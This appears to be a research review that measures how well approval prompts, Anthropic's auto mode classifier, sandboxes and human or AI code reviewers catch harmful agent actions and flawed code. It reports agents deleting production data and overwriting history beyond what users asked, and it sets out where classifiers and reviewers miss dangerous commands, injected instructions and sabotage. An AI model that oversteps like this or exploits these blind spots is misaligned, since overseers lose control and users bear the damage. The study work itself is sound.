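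None of these studies recorded whether the agents worked in a sandbox, so they can't show whether containment makes people read less. A company could look for this effect in its own records by comparing the defects that reach its users before and after it adopts a sandbox. Few companies could make this comparison. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that escape review, while 30% said theirs track how many tokens their AI tools use.

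## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Experimenters can test action approval by slipping a dangerous command into an ordinary session and seeing whether the human reviewer refuses it. Anthropic ran a large experiment of this kind in 2026 and cited the results when it gave most approvals in Claude Code to an automatic classifier.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

When an agent asks for approval, it pauses and shows the command it wants to run. The developer can allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse. A busy agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who complained that the requests defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

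Claude Code's users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, though, because most commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve those too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automatic reviewer, which is software and can't get tired, approves about 99% of the actions that need to leave the sandbox. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because agents may have proposed fewer bad commands.

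Users' own reports are better evidence. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of the practitioners, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. They seem to ration their attention, since 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

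Computer security researchers have known for years that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell as people saw the same warnings repeatedly. Attention recovers after a break, and changing a warning's appearance also helps. Yu and colleagues suspected a similar habituation in code review but found it hard to distinguish from earned trust.

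Many users avoid the prompts, so their realistic alternative to an automatic approver is no approver. By June 2026, 49.5% of the people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved automatic approval of every action.

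### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap must come from the fact that a plan can be wrong in many ways without being dangerous. Even someone who read plans and commands equally closely would reject more plans.

But the gap probably also reflects where people pay attention. A plan comes once per task, in ordinary language, and the developer knows what they asked for. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they interrupt agents. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

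Approving a plan is closer to output review than to action approval, because the developer is judging whether the work will be what they wanted. But it can't replace output review. A plan for the refund function that said "check that the order belongs to the customer" would deserve approval, and the agent could still write the faulty check.

A company that knows its developers review code carefully shouldn't assume that they also read permission prompts carefully. Among developers who told Wu, Wermke and colleagues that they carefully review most or all agent-written code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could be due to chance.

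### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode, its automatic approver, would block the same commands.

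The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
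| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. So the tester adds about half a percentage point over the classifier alone, and has to answer every prompt to do it.

Testers were worse at catching the unusual cases that auto mode's classifier got wrong. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of the ones it allowed (six of 116). If testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. It seems that the harmful commands the classifier allows also tend to look harmless to people.

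Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved them. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared much about a computer that wasn't theirs.

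That last possibility is a weakness of the design, because nobody's own project was at risk. A developer might read more carefully before letting an agent act on a production database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester also faced only one planted command among many harmless ones. This is realistic, but it means the experiment measured how people respond to a rare dangerous command while clicking through routine prompts, not how many dangerous commands they would catch if they set out to read every prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how many of the 143 refusals came from recognizing the danger.

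In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, comments on Anthropic's article. He accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. That is reasonable, since Anthropic sells the product and advertises in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

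### What careful approval could catch

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

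Yan's participants had several advantages over the testers. They read descriptions in plain language instead of shell commands, answered only 18 prompts, and should have refused more than a third of them. Still, the result suggests that the testers' low score doesn't reflect a fixed limit on human attention.

Asking participants less often didn't help by itself. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions automatically and left ten for the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than those who answered all 18 prompts. A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

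A careful reader also needs the prompt to contain the relevant facts, and shell commands often leave them out. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard way to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file. The prompt shows the same text in a project where the command removes only the build files and in one where it removes the source code and its history.

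The proposed solution is to run the command first, in a disposable copy of the workspace with no network, and then give a model a short report of what changed. The system keeps the changes if the model approves them and discards them otherwise. The experiment used 102 tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary tool, each paired with a harmless version. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, and harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. Containment improves approval here because the sandbox makes it safe to see what a command does before deciding whether to keep the result.

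### How auto mode decides, and how often it is wrong

Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

It allows the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project, without a check. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

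A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks those actions. The second pass cuts the false alarm rate on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on one set of real dangerous actions it raises the share that get through from 6.6% to 17%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

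Researchers have tested auto mode on several kinds of harmful action. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent deliberately vague requests, such as a remark that an old computing job "could use attention". Similar jobs in the same system belonged to other people.

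| Harmful actions | Share that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after strengthening | 12%, then 7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had asked for | 17% |
| 142 unsafe actions on vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday use, because it was measured on real mistakes by a well-meaning agent. But it rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

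Vague requests make consent much harder to judge, which helps explain the 81%. File edits explain much of the rest. Of the 115 unsafe actions that auto mode allowed in Ji and colleagues' test, 51 were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. When the usual deletion tool was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the stored items instead. The classifier still allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues designed the test to be hard and warn against comparing its results with the 17%. They ran it no later than April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

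Auto mode did best against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against those models with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Given these error rates, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned permission checks off, but "arguably a regression" for those who were carefully approving every action. Its August article still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

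### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

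This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have based the choice on the work they were doing. For example, if 30% of the flagged manual sessions and 10% of the flagged auto mode sessions involved production systems, and a fifth of production sessions but no others caused serious harm in either mode, the rates of serious harm would be 6% and 2%. That is close to what Anthropic found, even though both modes would be equally safe. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that manual sessions involved production systems more often, because Anthropic recommends more human review for production work. The bias could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, if people used it for long unattended tasks with more chances for something to go wrong.

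The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the agent behaved no better. Some manual users had presumably written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets such rules aside, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody checked before. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than manual approval in practice, but it can't show how much better auto mode is.

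### What auto mode leaves to sandboxes and reviewers

Auto mode automates the approval of an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the equivalent feature in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox's boundary stays the same and only the approver changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the division of labour between the sandbox and the reviewer with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without needing approval, so the automatic reviewer never examined them. It approved 713 of the other 720.

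A classifier can't replace a sandbox, because once it wrongly allows a command, that command can use whatever access the session has. Willison imagines a software package with instructions to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. The command would look routine, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox that held no secrets would limit the damage even if the agent ran the tool.

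Auto mode also doesn't check whether the finished code is right. It would have let the agent write the faulty refund function without consulting the classifier, because that was an edit inside the project. Anthropic justifies skipping these edits because developers can review them through version control, but this justification depends on developers doing that review. One of the classifier's default rules protects the review step by blocking an agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch.

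In the expected-loss model with five harmful runs, half of the 1,000 units lost without safeguards came from flawed output. If approval caught harmful runs at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, habitual clicking would reduce the total loss to 932 units and auto mode to 555. Adding a sandbox to auto mode would reduce it to about 503 units, 500 of which would come from flawed output.

Auto mode may also give reviewers more to read. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of these users may have been more productive already, but if auto mode caused the increase, their colleagues have about a quarter more pull requests to review.

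## Experiments on finding flaws in finished code

The expected-loss model used an invented figure, 40%, for the share of flawed outputs that reviewers catch. Experimenters can measure the real share by giving developers code with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they report. In ordinary reviews, the share of developers who found a given flaw has ranged from 3% to 65%, depending mostly on the kind of flaw.

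### Developers reviewing code with known vulnerabilities

In one early experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security problems in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and two kinds of flaw that let an attacker act through another user's browser. Nobody found all seven. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that the reviewers' overall effectiveness was low and varied widely, and that neither experience nor education predicted it. The reviewers were looking only for vulnerabilities, which people reviewing a colleague's pull request rarely do.

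Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran an experiment that was closer to everyday review. Their 146 participants, most of whom worked in software, read a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. They didn't know the study was about security. Each version of the change had an ordinary bug in how it handled an unusual case, plus one vulnerability. The vulnerability was SQL injection for 80 participants. The other 66 read code that accepted a number without checking it, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one.

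Of 80 participants, 52 reported the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 reported the unchecked number. Both flaws come from trusting what a user types, and the fixes are similar. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues think the SQL injection was easier to find because it has a textbook attack that developers recognize on sight, whereas reviewers have to imagine for themselves what a negative number would do.

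This suggests that reviewers may miss the flaw in the refund function, which resembles the unchecked number more than the SQL injection. To notice it, a reviewer has to imagine a customer entering someone else's order number. The participants did best on the SQL injection, where a company needs human reviewers least because scanners can already look for it.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Some people evidently knew how to spot the SQL injection but hadn't been thinking about security, while a reminder wasn't enough for most of those who had missed the unchecked number.

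In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested reminders by giving groups different instructions. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, which contained two vulnerabilities. If the database reported an error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. One group of 33 got no special instructions, while the researchers told another group of 41 to look for security problems.

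The table combines the two experiments. For the 2021 flaws, the last column counts everyone who had found the flaw by the end of the second look. For the 2022 flaws, it gives the results for the separate group that received security instructions.

| Flaw | Ordinary review | With a warning or security instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
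| Unusual-case bug (2021) | 76 of 146 (52%) | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| Password in the log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

*Less is More* reports an eightfold increase in the likelihood of finding a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds. Across both flaws, the share that participants found rose from 12% to 54%, a little more than fourfold, which is still a very large effect for a sentence of instructions.

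Two other groups also received a security checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen for this change. Neither group did significantly better than the group with instructions alone. Knowing that the review was about security seems to have mattered more than having a checklist.

A company could copy the instruction with almost no effort, but reviewers who concentrate on security might miss more problems of other kinds. The 2022 experiment couldn't detect this because the researchers had removed all other known problems from the code.

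Participants who missed the flaws often said they had been concentrating on things like structure and readability, or didn't know enough about security. A few thought security was somebody else's job. One who missed the MD5 problem wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Reviewers at a company that advertises its sandbox could easily make a similar assumption, although nobody has tested this.

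These rates may be too high or too low for real workplaces. Both experiments used volunteers and excluded people who didn't finish or showed little sign of trying, so the participants were probably more diligent than average. Every change contained a vulnerability, whereas most real changes don't, and people who rarely find anything may stop looking hard. On the other hand, the participants were reading unfamiliar code and had nothing at stake. A developer who knows the shop's refund rules is more likely to notice a function that breaks them.

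### What reviewers expect to find and what they comment on

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. The participants' main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but the comments were less about defects than the participants expected.

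*A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws.

The experiments suggest that a lack of defects doesn't fully explain why reviewers make few comments about them. The code in the 2022 experiment had two serious vulnerabilities, and the group without security instructions found 12% of them while commenting on other things.

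The same gap means detection rates also leave out part of what a company loses when review stops. Reviewers learn how the code works, keep track of their colleagues' work and come to share responsibility for the code. A sandbox does none of this, and AI reviewers seem to do little of it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. People's comments also covered understanding the code, testing it and passing on knowledge.

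### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

The experiments by Braz and her colleagues predate coding agents. Reviewers might treat an agent's code differently, either because they distrust it or because they assume the agent has already checked it.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an eye tracker. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four short Python files for up to ten minutes each. People had written all the code before AI coding assistants became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so any difference in their behaviour came from the label, not the code.

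Participants spent more time on a passage when it had the label, up to 60% more for complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between stops, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change, so the label didn't make them read in finer detail.

The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not count how many the participants found. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance. An earlier eye-tracking study they cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. But in another study they cite, reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at its tests. Doing that would be a poor strategy for the refund function, because both of its tests pass.

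The experiment also can't show what happens over months of reviewing agents' work. Reviewers may notice a warning label during a one-hour session but stop noticing it after a thousand pull requests.

Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt printed in the label, either as background or as a statement of what the code should do. The prompt is useful for finding flaws that depend on intent. Without the prompt "let customers claim refunds on their own orders", for example, a reviewer of the refund function would have to work out the shop's policy before checking the code against it.

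### AI reviewers on bugs from real projects

The automatic reviewers in Codex and Claude Code's auto mode judge an agent's actions. Other AI reviewers read finished pull requests, and a company that stops human review might keep using one.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on mistakes that real developers had made. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with one known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug was found later, and the researchers traced it to the pull request that introduced it.

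The AI reviewer gets the pull request and a copy of the project as it stood at the time, and isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. The review counts as a success if at least two of three other AI models judge that one of the top five findings matches the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of these judgements and almost always agreed with them.

The best reviewer used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9% of the bugs, at a cost of about three dollars per pull request. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those found later. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February 2026, found 47.7%, so these figures may quickly go out of date.

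The human detection rate is 50% because the researchers chose half of the bugs from each group, so comparing it with the AI's 71.9% doesn't show that the AI beat human reviewers. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, so the true detection rates of both people and AI could be lower.

If human reviewers catch half of these bugs and the AI catches 64.2% of the rest, together they catch 82.1% and miss 17.9%. The AI alone misses 28.1%, so a company that drops its human reviewers but keeps the AI would let through about 1.6 times as many of these bugs.

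That calculation assumes that people review the same way when they have the AI's comments, which may not be true. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The comments seem to have steered their attention toward what the AI had already flagged.

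#### Where AI reviewers fail

Six large models from Anthropic and OpenAI usually looked in the right file but often missed the bug. They opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The reviewers spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of them.

Some were misled by the author's account of the change. In a pull request for Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was meant to do. The refund function could mislead a reader in a similar way, since it calls the right permission function in the right place. In the token-deletion flaw described earlier, a language model likewise mistook a useless check for protection. Descriptions can help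 a careful reader judge what the author intended, but evidently they can also persuade a reader that the code does it.

The AI reviewers were better at finding bugs that were visible in the changed lines than bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project. In a second set of 800 pull requests, from two private repositories at one large company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Companies considering AI review should therefore expect worse results on their own code than on popular open-source projects.

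People and AI also tend to miss different things. Human reviewers were relatively good at catching problems that would make the code hard to maintain, while the AI was better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. On this evidence, human reviewers, whom companies are most tempted to drop, are not the ones who catch most of the dangerous bugs. But Yang, He and colleagues recommend keeping a person in charge of important changes, because the best AI missed so many known bugs.

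*Broken by Default* (2026) asked language models to review 89 samples of vulnerable code they had written themselves. The researchers had proved with a mathematical solver that each sample was vulnerable. The models recognized 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. As in the experiments by Braz and her colleagues, asking about security brought out knowledge that had gone unused before. But the models may also have been inclined to call any code vulnerable when asked, and the test included no safe code to check for this.

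### False alarms

Detection rates mean little without the rate of false alarms, which most of these experiments don't measure. A reviewer who objected to every line would catch every flaw, but the objections wouldn't show which lines were flawed.

The experiment with 30 hired developers is one exception. People who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report problems. Braz and her colleagues scored participants on whether they found the planted flaws, so their results don't show whether security instructions also led people to report problems in harmless code.

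CRBugBench has the same limitation. Opus 5 wrote about 6.3 findings per pull request, or roughly 6,300 in all, and its top ten findings included the known bug in 773 cases. The researchers did not judge the other 5,500 or so findings. Some probably describe real bugs that nobody had noticed, while others may be trivial or wrong. The benchmark also has no pull requests known to be free of bugs, so it can't measure how often the AI objects to good code.

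*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) provides better evidence. It measures both precision (the share of reported defects that are real) and recall (the share of real defects that the reviewer reports) over several rounds of review. Two existing AI review systems had poor combined scores, mainly because their recall was low. Some models missed many defects because they reported few. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 balanced precision and recall better. These models are weaker than the best ones in CRBugBench, so the results may not hold for current products.

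Developers' responses to AI review comments show only indirectly how well AI reviewers find flaws. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which developers left 60–70% of such comments unresolved, and Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, well below the rate for people's suggestions. Many of the rejected comments were presumably wrong or unimportant. But developers also ignore correct comments when they are busy, so an unresolved comment may describe a real bug.

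False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose that five changes in 1,000 are flawed, as in the expected-loss model, and a reviewer catches 65% of them but also objects to 5% of the sound changes (an invented figure). The reviewer will raise about three real alarms and 50 false ones. A developer who has to investigate all 53 may soon start dismissing them, and any real flaw dismissed this way will still reach users.

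### Backdoors and sabotage

None of the experiments above measured how well reviewers find backdoors or logic sabotage. Braz and her colleagues planted flaws that looked like ordinary mistakes and did not try to hide them. The bugs in CRBugBench are ones that developers found and fixed during normal work. Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers on hostile changes, and *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) cites one such benchmark, PRWeaver, which uses malicious pull requests.

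The measured rates probably overstate how often reviewers would catch sabotage, because honest mistakes include both obvious and obscure flaws, while a saboteur can choose the obscure ones. In the 2021 experiment, an attacker choosing between the two vulnerabilities would have picked the unchecked number, which 21% of reviewers found, over the SQL injection, which 65% found. A capable attacker could presumably devise a flaw that even fewer reviewers would find.

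Some backdoors may be no harder to find than accidental bugs. Sabotage sometimes needs extra code, such as a hidden condition that triggers it, and a reviewer may ask why that code is there. An accidental bug like the one in the refund function doesn't add suspicious code. Still, a company that fears an untrusted model has little basis for assuming that its reviewers would catch even one backdoor in five.

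### How many more flaws get through without review

Suppose that a company's agents produce *N* flaws and that review catches a fraction *c* of them. With review, *N*(1 − *c*) flaws get through. Without it, all *N* do. Ending review therefore multiplies the number of flaws that reach users by

*N* / [*N*(1 − *c*)] = 1 / (1 − *c*).

The measured rates give very different answers.

| Flaw | Caught in ordinary review | Multiplier when review ends |
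|---|---|---|
| Password in the log | 3% | 1.03 |
| Unchecked number | 21% | 1.27 |
| Unusual-case bug | 52% | 2.09 |
| SQL injection | 65% | 2.86 |

Ending review makes almost no difference at the lowest catch rate, where reviewers caught almost nothing, but it lets through nearly three times as many flaws at the highest. In the expected-loss model, where five flawed outputs each cause a loss of 100 units, review would save about 15 units at the lowest rate and 325 at the highest, compared with the 200 assumed earlier. If a company's flaws resemble the logged password, reading each change is worth at most 0.015 units, unless the company changes how its reviewers read. Telling them to look for security problems would raise the multiplier for that flaw from 1.03 to 1.86, so the company would then lose much more by ending review.

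A real company's code has a mixture of flaws, so *c* has to be the share that reviewers catch across all of them. If ten flaws in 100 are like the SQL injection and 90 are like the unchecked number, reviewers catch about 26, and ending review multiplies the number of flaws that escape by 1.34. The value of *c* also depends on how many changes people read. If reviewers catch 65% of the flaws in the changes they read, but read only three changes in ten, they catch about 20% overall, and the multiplier is 1.24.

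The formula assumes that the number of flaws going in stays the same, but it might not. Developers who know that nobody else will read a change may check it more carefully themselves, or may stop caring. A saboteur who no longer has to get past a reviewer can use cruder methods and try more often, so the multiplier is probably too low for deliberate flaws.

If agents write better code than people, that could offset the loss of review. A company that replaces reviewed human code with unreviewed agent code lets through the same number of flaws if the agents produce (1 − *c*) times as many flaws as people did. The agents' code would need 21% fewer flaws at the 21% detection rate and 65% fewer at the 65% rate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merged pull requests from agents were less likely than people's to contain a change that later caused a bug,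 but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four periods it examined. Some of the agents' advantage may also be due to the reviewers, since these changes had already been merged.

In the model, sandboxing the agent doesn't change the value of human review, but using an AI reviewer reduces it. At CRBugBench's rates, a human reviewer working alone would prevent 250 of the 500 units of loss from flawed outputs. With an AI reviewer already in place, adding the human would prevent only 51 more, because the AI finds about four-fifths of the bugs that people catch. The human would probably contribute more on private code, where the AI misses more bugs.

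## What sandboxes stopped and missed in released products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, is the most detailed public account of how sandboxes perform in use. It describes how the company confines its AI model Claude in three products, and which failures the company didn't foresee. Anthropic built the sandboxes and chose what to publish, but several of the incidents are embarrassing, which makes the account more believable than most vendors' material.

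### Anthropic's three designs

Besides Claude Code, the products are the chat service claude.ai and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work such as spreadsheets and reports. The table shows what the code Claude runs can reach in each product under the usual settings. The last column describes Cowork as Anthropic first released it, on the user's own computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork in a virtual machine |
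|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Files that the user uploads or adds to a project | Almost the whole computer | The folder that the user chooses |
| Can write | A temporary disk on Anthropic's servers | The project folder and a temporary folder | The same folder, unless it is read-only |
| Can contact | Approved package sources on individual plans, nothing on new enterprise accounts | Nothing until the user or auto mode's classifier approves the domain | Domains on an approved list |

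In claude.ai, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, so it can't damage the user's computer. The container's files disappear when the session ends. The user's data is still at risk, however. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that hidden instructions in a file or on a website could trick Claude into sending out documents or anything it reads from connected services. Turning off network access stops the code from doing this, but data can still leave through connected services, which the network setting doesn't cover.

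Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, so its sandbox uses operating system features to restrict shell commands on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. MCP servers (add-on programs that connect Claude to other tools) also run outside the sandbox when installed locally, and they have the developer's full access.

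The sandbox has exceptions too. If a command fails inside it, Claude can propose rerunning the command outside. With manual approval, the developer gets one more prompt to click through. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A company can disable both exceptions if it knows about them.

Few office workers can judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary for Cowork that didn't depend on anyone's approval. It put the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could access only the folder the user chose and a folder of Claude's settings, and the user's stored credentials stayed outside. In Claude Code, a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox, because a process there can run commands without restrictions. The first version of Cowork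 had no such process.

Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Claude Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs. The company says this had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines that code. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a permission system in the application, rather than the virtual machine, now governs the agent's own file reads and writes in local sessions.

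Most new Cowork sessions now run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers instead of on the user's computer, a change that Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates to July 2026. Sessions reach local files through a desktop app, and only in folders that the user has connected. This protects the computer better, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, not what Claude reads or does. Claude can still read email, browse the web and change files through whatever access the user has granted.

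### Fewer permission prompts

Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use when the company added the sandbox, according to its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Anthropic's staff may give Claude different work than other developers do.

The 84% is the drop in prompts, not the share of accidents or attacks that the sandbox stopped. A sandbox could cut prompts by that much and still let every serious attack through.

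Other companies also report large reductions in interruptions. In the sample from OpenAI's internal use described earlier, Codex carried out 93% of its actions inside the sandbox without needing approval. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in early 2026 that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which sandbox is best. But they all support the expected-loss model's result that a sandbox replaces most of the value of action approval.

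The 16 remaining prompts are probably more important than the 84 that disappeared, because many of them concern leaving the sandbox or contacting a new domain. Having fewer prompts may not make developers read them more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who answered ten prompts instead of 18 blocked no more of the actions that went too far.

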